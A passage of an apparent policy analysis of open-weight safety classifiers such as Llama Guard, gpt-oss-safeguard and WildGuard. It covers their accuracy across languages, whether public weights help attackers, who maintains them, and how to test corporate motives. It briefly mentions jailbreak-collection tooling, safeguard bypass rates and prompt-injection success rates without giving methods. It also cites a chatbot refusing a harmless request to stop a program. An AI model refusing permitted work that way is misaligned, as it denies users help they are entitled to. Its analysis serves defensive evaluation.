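Most of these tests are in English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but it used general-knowledge questions, which it notes do not directly measure how well the model applies a policy. The smaller model's best average was 76.8 per cent, with 81.9 in Spanish and 52.6 in Yoruba. A model that understands Yoruba so much less well than Spanish is unlikely to moderate it as reliably.

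Tasawong and colleagues tested moderation systems in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, using texts that native speakers wrote or checked. They scored the systems from 0 to 100 by the area under the precision-recall curve, the measure Meta had used for the first Llama Guard. On ordinary harmful prompts, the systems scored an average of 5.7 points lower in the regional languages than in English, and Llama Guard 4 fell by 8 points, from 92.6 to 84.6. The systems did worst in Tamil and Burmese.

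*PL-Guard* (2025) explains that Llama Guard supports eight languages, of which Thai is the only one from Southeast Asia, so the test doesn't show that Meta made a false claim. But the model will still return a verdict on a Burmese message, and a small company in Yangon couldn't tell from the verdict that Meta never meant the model for Burmese.

Local knowledge affected scores more than language did. Tasawong and colleagues included requests for content that encourages people to do what is forbidden or taboo in a particular country. Average scores on these requests were about 36 points lower than on the other culturally specific prompts, even in English. Two of the researchers work at Google, which makes ShieldGemma, but it also scored poorly on these requests.

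They also found that Llama Guard 3 misjudged more than 99 per cent of the cases in which an innocent-looking question led to a harmful answer, often passing both as safe. This weakness would be hard to notice in daily use, and a deployer that tested the safeguard with rude questions would miss it.

A small organisation can protect itself from some of these surprises quite cheaply. Two people could label 300 of its own messages in five hours each, for \$180 at the rate in the earlier example. If 100 of the messages were harmful and the safeguard caught 89, the organisation would know that the safeguard probably catches between about 81 and 94 per cent of such messages. It could also use the labels to choose a cut-off, the score at which its software acts on a message. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and the larger ShieldGemma did best with a cut-off of about 0.1 rather than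 the usual 0.5. A deployer that keeps the usual setting may get much less protection than the model could give it.

### Whether published weights help attackers

Some experts worry that the release itself weakens safeguards. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Canadian research institute Mila, told Nolan that publishing gpt-oss-safeguard "can help attackers as well as defenders". Anyone with the weights can look for the model's weaknesses in private, and Krueger expected this to make similar safeguards easier to bypass too. Nolan adds that attacks developed on open models sometimes work against closed ones. The release could therefore leave even companies that never installed gpt-oss-safeguard worse off.

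Mavroudis accepted that sharing how defences work might cause some short-term pain, but he thought it produces stronger defences in the long term because more people can find and repair the flaws. He also said OpenAI probably considers the risk to its own products low, since it has other safeguards and teams that keep looking for weaknesses.

Robert Trager, codirector of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gave a different reason for publishing. Determined people will get past the safeguards anyway, he argued, so it makes sense to share tools that work on "the less-determined folks". He said he and his colleagues had recently found, by accident, a method that defeated all the major developers' safeguards about 95 per cent of the time.

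Trager's argument is more convincing for a small deployer. On a hobby forum, most people who break the rules are angry or careless and will not spend an evening studying a model's weights. If such people send 198 of the 200 harmful messages a day, and the safeguard catches 89 per cent of their messages, it stops about 176. Even if the other two get through every time because the weights are public, the forum is much better off with the safeguard than with nothing.

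The calculation changes if those two messages cause most of the harm. On a support service for teenagers, one patient predator is more dangerous than a hundred insults, so Krueger's concern is serious there.

Mavroudis's reassurance about OpenAI does not apply to small deployers either. OpenAI can accept the risk of revealing one safeguard because it has several. A small company may have only the published one, and it benefits from other people's repairs only if somebody releases an improved version and the company installs it. All three experts were giving their judgement, and none offered figures on whether attacks succeeded more often after a release. The danger is greatest for a deployer that treats a published filter as its whole defence, and that deployer is also the most likely to feel falsely secure after installing it.

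### Whose idea of safety

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised a different objection in a VentureBeat interview that Nolan quotes. He argued that safety is not well defined, so any safety standard reflects the values of the organisation that creates it and the limits of its models. If the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, one company's view of safety could become established and cut short the search for what different parts of society need.

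gpt-oss-safeguard has no built-in policy, so a forum for gun collectors and a forum for primary-school teachers can give it opposite rules about pictures of rifles. In this respect it addresses Thickstun's concern better than a safeguard with fixed categories would, and much better than a closed service whose provider decides what counts as harmful.

But deployers that lack the time or expertise to write a policy will probably copy one, and OpenAI's are the most readily available. There are already small signs of this with the categories in Meta's Llama Guard. According to *PL-Guard*, the developers of PolyGuard, a safeguard for 17 languages, took a dataset from another research project and automatically converted its labels into Llama Guard's. Researchers also use OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard to judge how safe other companies' models are, as in *How I Aligned Your Model*.

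Even a deployer that writes every word of its policy depends on the model to interpret it. Tasawong and colleagues tested this by instructing three general models to consider the relevant country's norms when judging the hardest prompts. Gemma-SEA-LION, which was trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text, scored 7.3 points higher in the regional languages with this instruction. Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 2.7 points lower, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 1.5 points lower.

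Several of the researchers work at AI Singapore, which developed Gemma-SEA-LION, and they did not test gpt-oss-safeguard. The result is still plausible. Their annotators could not agree on whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. Such criticism is legal, but some Thais consider it improper. A forum in Bangkok can write its own rule on the subject, but a model trained on little material about Thailand may still fail to identify which posts break it.

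## Who controls and maintains the tools after release

If the operators of a forum in Bangkok find that their safeguard model misjudges posts about the royal family, they can report the problem to the developer and hope for a better version, try to correct the model themselves, or look for a version someone else has already corrected. How well these options work depends on what the developer released along with the weights and on who decides what goes into the next version.

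A copy of Llama Guard's weights downloaded in 2023 will classify the same text in the same way ten years later. But people invent new slang and new attacks, and the software needed to run the model changes. If only the developer can update a safeguard, it gradually becomes less useful once the developer stops updating it.

### What it takes to repair a safeguard

Suppose drug dealers on a hobby forum adopt a new code word, and the forum's safeguard passes every message that contains it. If the safeguard is gpt-oss-safeguard, the forum can add the word to its written policy. If that doesn't help, the forum has to collect examples and train the model further. It can try this with only the weights, but training on a few hundred messages about drugs can make a model worse at recognising other things, such as threats. If the forum also had the developer's training and test examples, it could mix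 the old training messages with the new ones to reduce that risk, then use the test examples to check that the model still catches threats.

Developers differ in how much of this they release. WildGuard, the third safeguard in the table, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute.

| | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Released to people who give their name, date of birth and organisation | Released | Released |
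| Training examples | Not released | Not released | About 87,000 |
| Test examples | Not released | Main test not released | 5,299 |
| Harm categories | A list from the MLCommons consortium, plus one of Meta's own | The deployer writes them | 13, which Ai2 chose |
| Next official version | Meta decides | OpenAI decides | Ai2 decides |

Ai2 published WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model, in June 2024. Like Llama Guard, it classifies whether a prompt or a reply is harmful, but it also detects whether the reply is a refusal. Dziri (2024), in *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*, gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A chatbot that answers with a lecture on violence has refused a harmless request. A safeguard that checks only for harm would not flag this refusal, because the lecture is harmless too.

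The dataset has about 92,000 training and test examples. Labeling the 87,000 training examples by hand, at a minute each and \$18 an hour, would cost about \$26,000, an expense that anyone building a successor to WildGuard can skip.

Ai2 also released the code for WildTeaming, a method that collected 105,000 tricks people had used to get around chatbots' restrictions and combines them into new attacks. The code may be the most valuable part for later maintenance, because other people can use it to produce new attacks when a fixed set becomes outdated.

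Other projects do reuse published data. PolyGuard, the safeguard for 17 languages, builds on another research project's dataset. Quickium had no such data from Meta and trained its classifiers on Llama Guard 3's labels, so the classifiers probably learned that model's mistakes too.

Published test examples can end up in the training data of other models, as Young suspected had happened with public prompts. Those models then score well on the test without being better safeguards. Whoever takes over WildGuard will need to write new test examples and keep some of them private.

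None of the three developers has given anyone else a say in the next official version. Users may publish their own corrected versions, but most deployers will never hear of them. If 500 small websites rent a safeguard from one hosting company, they will keep getting the uncorrected model until the host switches.

### Meta's turn from Llama to Muse

Meta is the closest thing to a natural experiment on what happens to a safety tool when its developer's interests change. It built Llama Guard alongside its Llama models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first of a new model family, and did not release the weights. If Meta had maintained Llama Guard mainly to support Llama, the updates should have stopped around then. The launch should have made little difference if Meta had maintained it mainly for deployers in general, because Llama Guard can screen any model.

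Meta released four generations of Llama Guard in just under 17 months. The fourth came out on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. Meta announced it together with Prompt Guard 2, a pair of small classifiers that detect prompt injection and jailbreaks, and LlamaFirewall. More than 15 months later, in August 2026, Meta's documentation still listed Llama Guard 4 and no successor. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page still had the heading "New Updated Model".

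Meta therefore stopped releasing new versions of Llama Guard about a year before Muse Spark appeared. At the earlier pace, a fifth version would have come out around October 2025. In May 2026, Meta was still recommending Llama Guard 3 to developers on a page about safeguards, 13 months after releasing its replacement.

The Purple Llama project had been busy until early 2025. Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source software, counted 278 changes to its repository by 32 people, the most active of whom made about 17 per cent. The project did not depend on one person, though most of the contributors may have worked at Meta. The repository had a guide for contributors but no governance document, so outsiders could propose changes without any written rule about who would accept them.

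These changes did not necessarily improve the safeguards. Protect AI's *meta-llama / Llama-Guard-3-8B* lists edits to Llama Guard 3 up to March 2025, and the later ones concern its documentation, metadata and settings, not its weights. Meta seems to have improved the models by releasing new versions rather than updating old ones. Small repairs to the surrounding software may have continued after April 2025, but they would not have made Llama Guard more accurate.

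Meta's turn away from Llama is the obvious explanation for the timing. Meta made each Llama Guard from a Llama model and released it under that generation's licence, and Llama 4 was the last generation before Muse. The turn may have begun long before April 2026, since Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* describes how Meta first retooled its AI work under Alexandr Wang. On the promotional reading, Llama Guard was an accessory to Llama and ended with it. A simple technical reading is that, without a new Llama model, Meta's engineers had no new model of their own to turn into a safeguard.

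### Muse Glimmer arrives without a safeguard

In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model for running AI agents on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favour of American open AI on the same day. Meta's list of the release, *Muse Glimmer*, contains several versions of the model and a small companion that makes it faster, but no safeguard. A new safeguard would have suited the occasion whether Meta wanted to help deployers or to impress officials.

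Meta's advice to users had changed too. Llama 4's model card, in a passage archived by ConductAtlas, told developers to add Meta's own protections, including Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, to whatever language model they used, Llama or not. The card for Meta's new model, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, repeats the sentence before that advice almost word for word but omits the advice itself. It strongly recommends additional guardrails without naming any, and says that Meta tested Muse Glimmer with "those safeguards" without having named any by that point. Meta apparently adapted the older text and removed the references to its own tools.

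It might have done so because the tools were out of date. Muse Glimmer's smallest version takes up about 17 GB of memory and is meant for graphics processors with 24 GB. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and would need about 24 GB by itself at the usual two bytes per parameter. If Meta compressed it as heavily as Muse Glimmer, it would still need about 6 GB, nearly all the remaining memory, which makes it a poor match for a laptop agent. Also, only one of Llama Guard 4's 14 categories of harmful content is about misusing a tool.

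The same excuse doesn't work for Prompt Guard 2, whose larger version has 86 million parameters and would take up well under 1 GB. It looks for prompt injection, which is a serious problem for Muse Glimmer: attackers succeeded 28.4 per cent of the time in a test that Meta reports. Prompt Guard 2 reads only 512 tokens at a time, so an agent that filled Muse Glimmer's context window of about 131,000 tokens would need 256 separate checks. But the classifier is fast, and Meta's documentation already explains how to split long texts, so Meta could at least have mentioned it.

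Meta has put more of the protection into the model instead. *Optime-30B*, a copy of Muse Glimmer by the user arpecious, includes the full model card, in which Meta says it trained the model to recognise prompt injection and handle permissions properly. Meta also advises deployers to have a person confirm any action that the agent cannot undo. For Muse Spark, which runs on Meta's own servers, the company also monitors live traffic for unexpected problems.

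This may protect Muse users better than a separate filter would, because a deployer cannot forget to install it. But it does not help a clinic that runs a model from Mistral or Alibaba, whereas Llama Guard could screen either model. Even if Meta does as much safety work as before, less of it is a public good.

Deployers may not have lost much, however. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught far more harmful requests than Llama Guard 4 in Waibl and colleagues' test, and gpt-oss-safeguard also did better. It is quite normal for a company to stop updating a product after competitors have overtaken it. Existing users have the most reason to complain, since many of them may assume that a safeguard from Meta is up to date.

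### OpenAI, ROOST and the promise of permanence

OpenAI's record with gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to judge because OpenAI released the model, as a preview, only in October 2025. The model has existed for less time than users have waited for a fifth Llama Guard. In 2026 OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, a form of maintenance that Llama Guard's users did not get after April 2025. A better policy can improve the model's verdicts straight away, but somebody would have to train the model further to teach it Yoruba.

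ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that worked with OpenAI on the release, might maintain the tools afterwards. Its founding president is Camille François, a professor at Columbia University. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes months of joint technical work with OpenAI. ROOST tested how well the model understood different policies, published a user guide and set up a GitHub community for people who use open models to protect online spaces. It also held a hackathon with OpenAI and Hugging Face in December 2025.

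All of this helps people use the model, but ROOST does not claim a right to change the official weights or to require OpenAI to train a new version. Like anyone else, ROOST could publish a modified version, but it would lack OpenAI's training examples unless OpenAI shared them. ROOST appears to act as an adviser and distributor.

ROOST also says that gpt-oss-safeguard is a permanent resource that can "never be withdrawn or rolled back". This is true of the copies people have downloaded, because OpenAI cannot cancel the Apache licence. Meta, by contrast, can end the Llama Guard 4 licence of a deployer that breaks its terms, and the deployer must then delete the model. But ROOST's promise covers only the existing version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which may catch fewer attacks every year.

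A partner like ROOST could matter more if OpenAI lost interest. ROOST already has a place where users can report failures and share policies, which would have helped Llama Guard's users after April 2025. If OpenAI also gave it the training and test examples, under confidentiality if necessary, ROOST could keep improving the model without OpenAI's engineers. It would then need money for computing power and staff, and it would matter whether that came from the companies whose models it was maintaining.

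### Nvidia buys the main host

Outsiders already do some of the maintenance that keeps Llama Guard running, though this work does not make it better at recognising harm. To run Llama Guard 4, most deployers use transformers, a free software library from Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *LlamaGuard-4 (based on v4.51.3)*, the company added the necessary code in a preview of the library and promised to make any repairs there. The library has since reached version 5. If a later version dropped Llama Guard 4, deployers would have to keep using old software, which might contain security flaws. Mozilla.ai, a company that Mozilla set up, maintains other software that developers can use to call Llama Guard.

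Hugging Face also hosts the weights of Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard, so its independence matters to anyone who relies on either. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for \$12.93 billion and had promised to keep it open. Open Source For You's *Nvidia Hands Over the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation* describes Hugging Face as already part of Nvidia.

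Nvidia makes its own safeguard models and will now own the place where deployers look for its competitors' models. It could put NemotronGuard at the top of the search results, or be slow to fix problems with downloads of Google's ShieldGemma. It has little reason to do either, since it sells more chips if deployers can find a model they like, whoever made it.

Nvidia has more to gain from favouring its own processors. Hugging Face's programmers decide which hardware the transformers library supports first and how well a model runs on it. If a new safeguard worked on Nvidia's chips at release but on AMD's or Intel's only six months later, a hospital with Intel machines would have to wait or buy new ones. Such bias would be hard to prove, because programmers already tend to write for Nvidia's chips first. Comparing the delays before and after the acquisition would give some indication.

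Deployers have some protection, since anyone can copy gpt-oss-safeguard to another host and redistribute it. The licence for Llama Guard 4 also allows copying, as long as the copy includes Meta's terms. Moving everyone to a new host would be much harder than copying the files, because so many companies' software fetches models from Hugging Face automatically. A promise to keep the site open is therefore valuable, but it would protect deployers better if someone other than Nvidia could enforce it.

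### A neutral home for the alliance

Nvidia gave up control of the Open Secure AI Alliance while taking over Hugging Face. About five weeks after Nvidia launched the alliance, the Linux Foundation announced on 2 September that the alliance would move to the foundation. Mistral had joined by then, according to The Stack.

An early criticism was that Nvidia had announced a long list of members but no public charter, independent board, technical steering committee or clear source of money. If Nvidia kept organising, funding and directing the work, the alliance would depend on one company even if all its software was open. That would fit poorly with Nvidia's own warning about depending on a few closed providers. The alliance's move to the Linux Foundation answers part of this criticism. According to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), the organisations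 describe the foundation as a neutral home for developing open tools, shared standards and defensive practices.

How neutral it is will depend on the rules. Those of another of the foundation's projects, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), are one example. Under *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023), a governing board guides the organisation, which raises money for technical work. Each technical group has its own charter, and anyone may take part in the work without being a member. A small deployer could therefore join a discussion about a tool it uses, but would not necessarily have a vote on the budget.

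The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, has a membership form but no charter or list of board members. It invites members to contribute tools and help shape guidance for policymakers. Handing the alliance to a foundation could help Nvidia attract tools and influence policy, since companies are more willing to share work with a neutral body and officials are more willing to listen to one. Nvidia has given up some control, but it may keep most of its influence if it remains the largest contributor.

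After the move, Meta and OpenAI still control the best-known safeguards. Neither has handed its models to the alliance, so the foundation has no say in whether Llama Guard gets a fifth version.

Neutral control matters most for the alliance's plan to collect reports of AI security failures. Participants published a draft of the plan, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August, according to Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence. The working group would warn those affected and turn repeated failures into recommendations that everyone can use. This could provide a regular supply of evidence about where safeguards fail, which weights alone do not provide.

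Suppose a bank reports that an attacker got past a safeguard made by another member of the alliance. The developer would probably want time to fix the flaw before anyone else hears of it, while other banks using the safeguard would want to know that day. Somebody has to decide how long to wait, and the bank will want to know who decides before it reports anything.

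## Which evidence would tell the two explanations apart

An observation helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If members of the Open Secure AI Alliance start reporting failures in their own products, defenders of the alliance will call it a sign of good faith. Critics could reply that companies selling security software do well when customers hear about failures. Before counting the reports as evidence, each side should ask how likely they would be if the other side were right.

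Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability, turns this rule into arithmetic. Let $B$ be the public-benefit explanation, $M$ the promotional (marketing) explanation and $O$ an observation. Then

$$\frac{P(B \mid O)}{P(M \mid O)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(O \mid B)}{P(O \mid M)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the observation. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the observation if $B$ is true divided by its probability if $M$ is true. Their product is the new odds. A likelihood ratio close to 1 barely changes the odds, even if the observation looks telling.

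### A weak sign and a strong one

When Meta released Llama Guard 4, SecurityWeek reported that it was also available on Meta's new Llama API, an online service for using the company's models. This is probably only weak evidence of promotion, because a tool released for public benefit also has to run somewhere, and developers know their own products best. Suppose that 95 per cent of promotional releases and 80 per cent of public-benefit releases would mention the developer's other products. (All the probabilities here are invented.) The likelihood ratio of public benefit to promotion is then 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would now give the promotional one 54 per cent.

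Suppose a developer keeps funding a safeguard after abandoning the models it sold with that safeguard. Even a sincere developer might cut the budget, so assume the probability of continued funding is 50 per cent under the public-benefit explanation and perhaps 5 per cent under the promotional one. Continued funding is then ten times as likely under the public-benefit explanation, which would raise the same person's belief in that explanation from 50 to 91 per cent. A sceptic who began at 20 per cent would end at 71 per cent.

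The funding stopping would be much weaker evidence than the funding continuing. Continued funding would be surprising from a company that cared only about sales, but plenty of well-meant projects also lose their funding. The probability that the funding stops is 50 per cent under the public-benefit explanation and 95 per cent under the promotional one, a ratio of 0.53. Someone who began at 50 per cent would then give the promotional explanation a probability of 66 per cent.

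These percentages are valid only if one of the two explanations is right. Both may be wrong, because a release may have no main motive, for instance if an engineer asked to publish some code and no manager objected.

### Signs with a common cause

The likelihood ratios of several weak signs can be multiplied only if the signs are independent under each explanation. Suppose a launch post mentions the developer's products, the sample code uses them, the tool carries the brand name and the listed partners are customers. If each sign has a probability of 90 per cent under the promotional explanation and 60 per cent under the other, its ratio is 1.5. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 5, which would raise the probability of the promotional explanation from 50 to 84 per cent.

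The multiplication is valid only if, under each explanation, the signs occur independently of one another. If a marketing department handled the launch, all four may follow from that one fact. In the extreme case, where they always appear together, the four signs are worth no more than one, and the correct figure is 60 per cent. For two signs the general rule is

$$P(O_1, O_2 \mid M) = P(O_1 \mid M) \times P(O_2 \mid O_1, M)$$

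and likewise for $B$. The second sign counts only for what it adds once the first is known. Given a post full of product names, sample code that uses those products might be 95 per cent likely under one explanation and 90 under the other, a factor of barely 1.06.

Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Scout, one of its Llama 4 models. It removed the specialised parts that process only some of the text and kept the part that processes all of it. That decision largely explains why Llama Guard 4 has the Llama licence and was released alongside other Llama products, and perhaps why it has no successor. A critic who cites these as three signs of a commercial motive is therefore counting much the same evidence three times.

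### Ten observations

The ratings below are judgements, and a particular release could easily be an exception.

| Observation | If mainly promotional | If mainly for public benefit | How well it discriminates | Is the data public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post mentions the developer's products | Nearly always | Usually | Hardly at all | Yes |
| Tool works equally well with rivals' models | Less often | Usually | Moderately | Yes, if someone runs the test |
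| Company uses the same tool internally | Often | Often | Poorly | Rarely |
| Developer publishes unfavourable results | Mostly minor ones | Serious ones too | Moderately | Only what it publishes |
| Release comes just before a vote or policy deadline | More often than chance | About as often as chance | Poorly for one release, better for many | Yes |
| Funding continues after commercial interest lapses | Rarely | Sometimes | Well if it continues, poorly if it stops | New versions are, budgets are not |
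| Developer supports binding rules on the same risk | Seldom, unless they burden rivals more | Often, unless it thinks them badly designed | Moderately | Public positions only |
| Developer releases training and test data | Seldom | Often, unless privacy or security prevents it | Moderately | Yes |
| Tool addresses a danger that does not affect sales | Rarely | Sometimes | Well | Mostly |
| Internal papers from before the release give a reason | Sales, reputation or policy | Protecting others | Well, if candid | No |

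A company's own use of a tool it releases deserves less weight as evidence than it usually gets. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes ADR, a system Uber uses to reconstruct what its AI agents did and why. It handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices. That is a good reason to think the system works, but weak evidence of why Uber published parts of it, because a company that has already built a tool for itself can release it with little extra effort whatever its motive. Uber released "key components" rather than the whole system, so outsiders may also get less protection than Uber does. If a company kept back a much better version for no security reason, that would be stronger evidence of its motive than internal use is.

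How well a safeguard works with rivals' models is easier to check. Researchers could give the same prompts to several companies' models, have people label the answers, and count how many of the harmful ones the safeguard catches. If it caught 90 of 100 harmful answers from its developer's own model and 75 of 100 from a rival's, the gap could reflect favouritism, or the developer may have trained the safeguard on its own model's answers simply because it had them. The developer's response after users pointed out the gap would be more revealing, because it would then know about the problem.

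Support for binding rules is harder to interpret. A large company may favour a rule that its free tool already satisfies and that would be expensive for smaller competitors. A company may also oppose a rule because it thinks the rule would fail. Support is informative when the rule would restrict the company's own products and its tool does not satisfy the rule. Such support is a costly signal, because it would be expensive for a company with no interest in safety.

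The same evidence can also become stronger or weaker over time. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to become much more interested in the risks of AI systems interacting. A free tool for that problem would have been a fairly strong sign of concern for the public at the time. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the same tool would probably also help sales, so it would be weaker evidence of that concern.

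### What a study of greenwashing measured

Publishing some unfavourable results is not enough if a developer leaves out the ones that matter most. The model card for Meta's Muse Glimmer includes two unflattering comparisons. On a test of how models handle private information, Muse Glimmer had a violation rate of 26.4 per cent, against 12.1 per cent for Google's Gemma, and Gemma also resisted prompt injection slightly better. Alibaba's Qwen did worse than both on each test. Meta deserves some credit for publishing figures that favour Google, but readers cannot tell from them how many other safety tests Meta ran, or their results.

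Research on corporate greenwashing offers a way to measure this kind of omission. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied 4,750 listed companies headquartered in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007. They used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates companies' environmental impact, to examine whether companies reported their relatively harmless environmental effects and left out the worse ones.

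An earlier version of the paper, by Marquis and Toffel, explains the calculation:

$$\text{selective disclosure} = \frac{\text{indicators disclosed}}{\text{relevant indicators}} - \frac{\text{damage from disclosed indicators}}{\text{total damage}}$$

In their example, a railway company produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them. The first ratio is 0.81, which makes the company look very open. But those 22 pollutants cause only 51 per cent of its environmental damage, so its score is 0.81 − 0.51, or 0.30. The highest possible score is close to 1, for a company that reports nearly everything except what does the harm. A company that reports only its worst pollutant gets a negative score. Companies that report everything and companies that report nothing both get zero, so the measure can detect a misleading selection but can't distinguish full disclosure from none.

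Trucost estimated the damage by dividing each company's revenue among 464 industries, working out the likely emissions and resource use for each, and multiplying these by the cost to society per ton. Marquis and Toffel then compared companies' scores with how much damage they did and how closely outsiders were likely to watch them, allowing for size, industry, profitability and home-country conditions.

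Marquis and Toffel found that the worst polluters disclosed less selectively than other companies. A company whose environmental record was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) worse scored about 0.1 lower on selective disclosure, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Their explanation is that heavy polluters expect activists and journalists to catch them. The number of environmental groups in a country had no overall effect, but the difference between heavy and light polluters was larger in countries with more of these groups. Companies that also listed their shares abroad scored −0.106 on average, against −0.051 for the others. Both averages are below zero, so the typical company was not greenwashing by this measure.

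A weakness of the main result is that the selectiveness score and the environmental record both depend on Trucost's estimates. If greenhouse gases cause most of the damage at heavy polluters, and companies report greenhouse gases more readily than other pollutants, heavy polluters will have low selectiveness scores even if nobody is watching them. Adjusting for industry probably removes only part of this effect.

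### Applying the measure to AI companies

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments already provides roughly the first half of the calculation. Companies met 53 per cent of its 30 indicators on average. They averaged 17 per cent on the three indicators about protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, and about 57 per cent on the other 27.

The second half needs weights for the different risks. If stolen model weights accounted for half of the total risk, the weighted average would be about 37 per cent, and the selective disclosure score would be 0.53 − 0.37, or 0.16. If they accounted for a tenth, matching their share of the indicators (three of 30), the score would be zero. Trucost could draw on pollution registers and published estimates of damage per ton. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so researchers would have to ask several panels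 of experts for weights and report how much the score varied between panels.

A high score would not prove bad faith either. Wang and colleagues point out that companies may keep their protections secret for security reasons, and that some of the companies do little model development. The measure would be more useful for comparing similar developers, or one developer before and after outsiders began to examine it. If scrutiny works as it seems to in the environmental study, the most selective accounts of AI safety may come from less prominent companies, not from Meta or OpenAI.

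### Release dates and legislative calendars

Researchers could test whether releases are timed for political effect using only public data. They would collect the release dates of, say, 60 safety tools and mark the two weeks before each important vote, hearing or consultation deadline. If those periods covered 20 per cent of all days, about 12 releases would fall inside them by chance. A much higher count, such as 21, would suggest political timing.

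Model launches could explain the excess. Suppose 40 of the tools came out with a new model and 20 came out alone, and that 16 of the 40 and 5 of the 20 fell in the marked periods. The expected number by chance for the 20 is 4, so the tools released alone would show almost no excess. The rest of the excess would come from the models' launch dates. A company might choose those dates for political reasons too, but it has many other reasons to launch a model on a given day.

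Conferences and security incidents can also make announcements look politically timed. On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation published the alliance's draft plan for sharing incident reports, Mistral released Shieldstral and Amazon joined the alliance. The Black Hat security conference opened in Las Vegas that day, and NVIDIA mentions it in the first sentence of its post. The White House presented its plan for reviewing advanced models on the same day, so the announcements would look timed to that plan if a researcher checked only the political calendar. The attack on Hugging Face in July had already made both security companies and officials pay attention to the subject.

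The researchers would have to choose the list of political events before looking at the release dates. Otherwise, they could add legislatures until almost any release date fell just before an event. Finding no pattern still would not rule out safety-washing, because a company can cite an old tool as easily as a new one. Meta, for example, cited Llama Guard to NTIA three months after releasing it.

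### Harm rates at small deployers

A second study would measure what the tools do for the organisations they are meant for. Researchers could follow 100 small deployers that install a free safeguard and 100 similar ones that do not. They would sample 1,000 messages from each deployer before the installation date and 1,000 after, and have them labelled by people who don't know which group each message came from. At a minute per message and \$18 an hour, labelling all 400,000 would cost \$120,000.

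| Harmful messages that reached users, per 10,000 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers that installed the safeguard | 30 | 18 | −12 |
| Similar deployers that did not | 28 | 24 | −4 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −8 |

On these invented figures, the safeguard prevented about 8 harmful messages in every 10,000. Comparing adopters only with their own past would have given 12, because something else, perhaps better chatbots, was reducing harm everywhere. With samples of this size, chance alone could move the estimate by about 6 in either direction, and by more if the deployers differed a lot.

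Organisations don't adopt safeguards at random, though. A forum might install one in the same month that it hires a moderator, and the safeguard would get credit for the moderator's work. Or it might install one after an unusually bad month, when the harm rate was likely to fall anyway. Researchers could deal with both problems by offering free installation help to 200 deployers that wanted it. Half, chosen by lot, would get the help at once, and the rest would wait six months. The tools are free but setting them up costs money, so many small deployers might agree.

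This study would provide much better evidence about effects than about motives, because a company that wants only publicity can still release an excellent filter. But if the safeguard reduced harm for deployers using its developer's own models and did almost nothing for those using rivals' models, the promotional explanation would become more likely. If it helped nobody, and the developer knew that but kept advertising it, the public-benefit explanation would be hard to maintain.

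### Budgets and internal documents

The most direct evidence is inside the companies. An auditor or a court could obtain the documents in which managers discussed a release, and the budgets from before and after it. Records of rejected options would be especially useful. If a manager turned down an inexpensive change that would have made a safeguard work better with rivals' models, and gave the rivals as the reason, that record would be better evidence of the company's motives than any launch post.

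Stated reasons, even private ones, are less reliable evidence than budget decisions. An engineer who wants to protect small deployers may write that a free safeguard will attract cloud customers, because she knows her managers will approve only a business case. Employees at another company may write about responsibility because its lawyers taught them to. If a company cut the project as soon as the forecast of new customers fell, while demand from existing users held steady, commercial interest was probably why it had funded the project.

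How the documents became public would matter too. In a lawsuit, lawyers choose the pages that help their side, and companies that end up in court may not be typical. A voluntary audit has the opposite problem, since the companies that agree to one probably have less to hide. Researchers would need the complete file for each release. Two people could then code the reasons independently, much as Wang and colleagues had two researchers score each company. The company's name could be removed first, but this would often be futile because the documents would describe a product that everyone in the field recognises.

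### Four releases compared

For the four releases discussed most so far, a large part of the evidence is missing.

| | Llama Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard | Open Secure AI Alliance | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works equally well with rivals' models | Unknown | Unknown | Varies by tool | Unknown |
| Used by its own developer | Unknown | OpenAI uses a related model that it did not release | Uber's ADR is; many others unknown | Unknown |
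| Unfavourable results published | Some | Several | Unknown | Unknown |
| Timing | Five months after the White House commitments | Unknown | While the White House considered limits on Chinese open models | Unknown |
| Continued after commercial interest lapsed | No new version since April 2025 | Too early | Too early | Unknown |
| Developer's position on binding rules | Meta asked for delay in 2024 | Unknown | Nvidia opposed blanket restrictions on open models | Unknown |
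| Training and test data released | No | No, apart from public datasets used as tests | Varies by tool | Yes |
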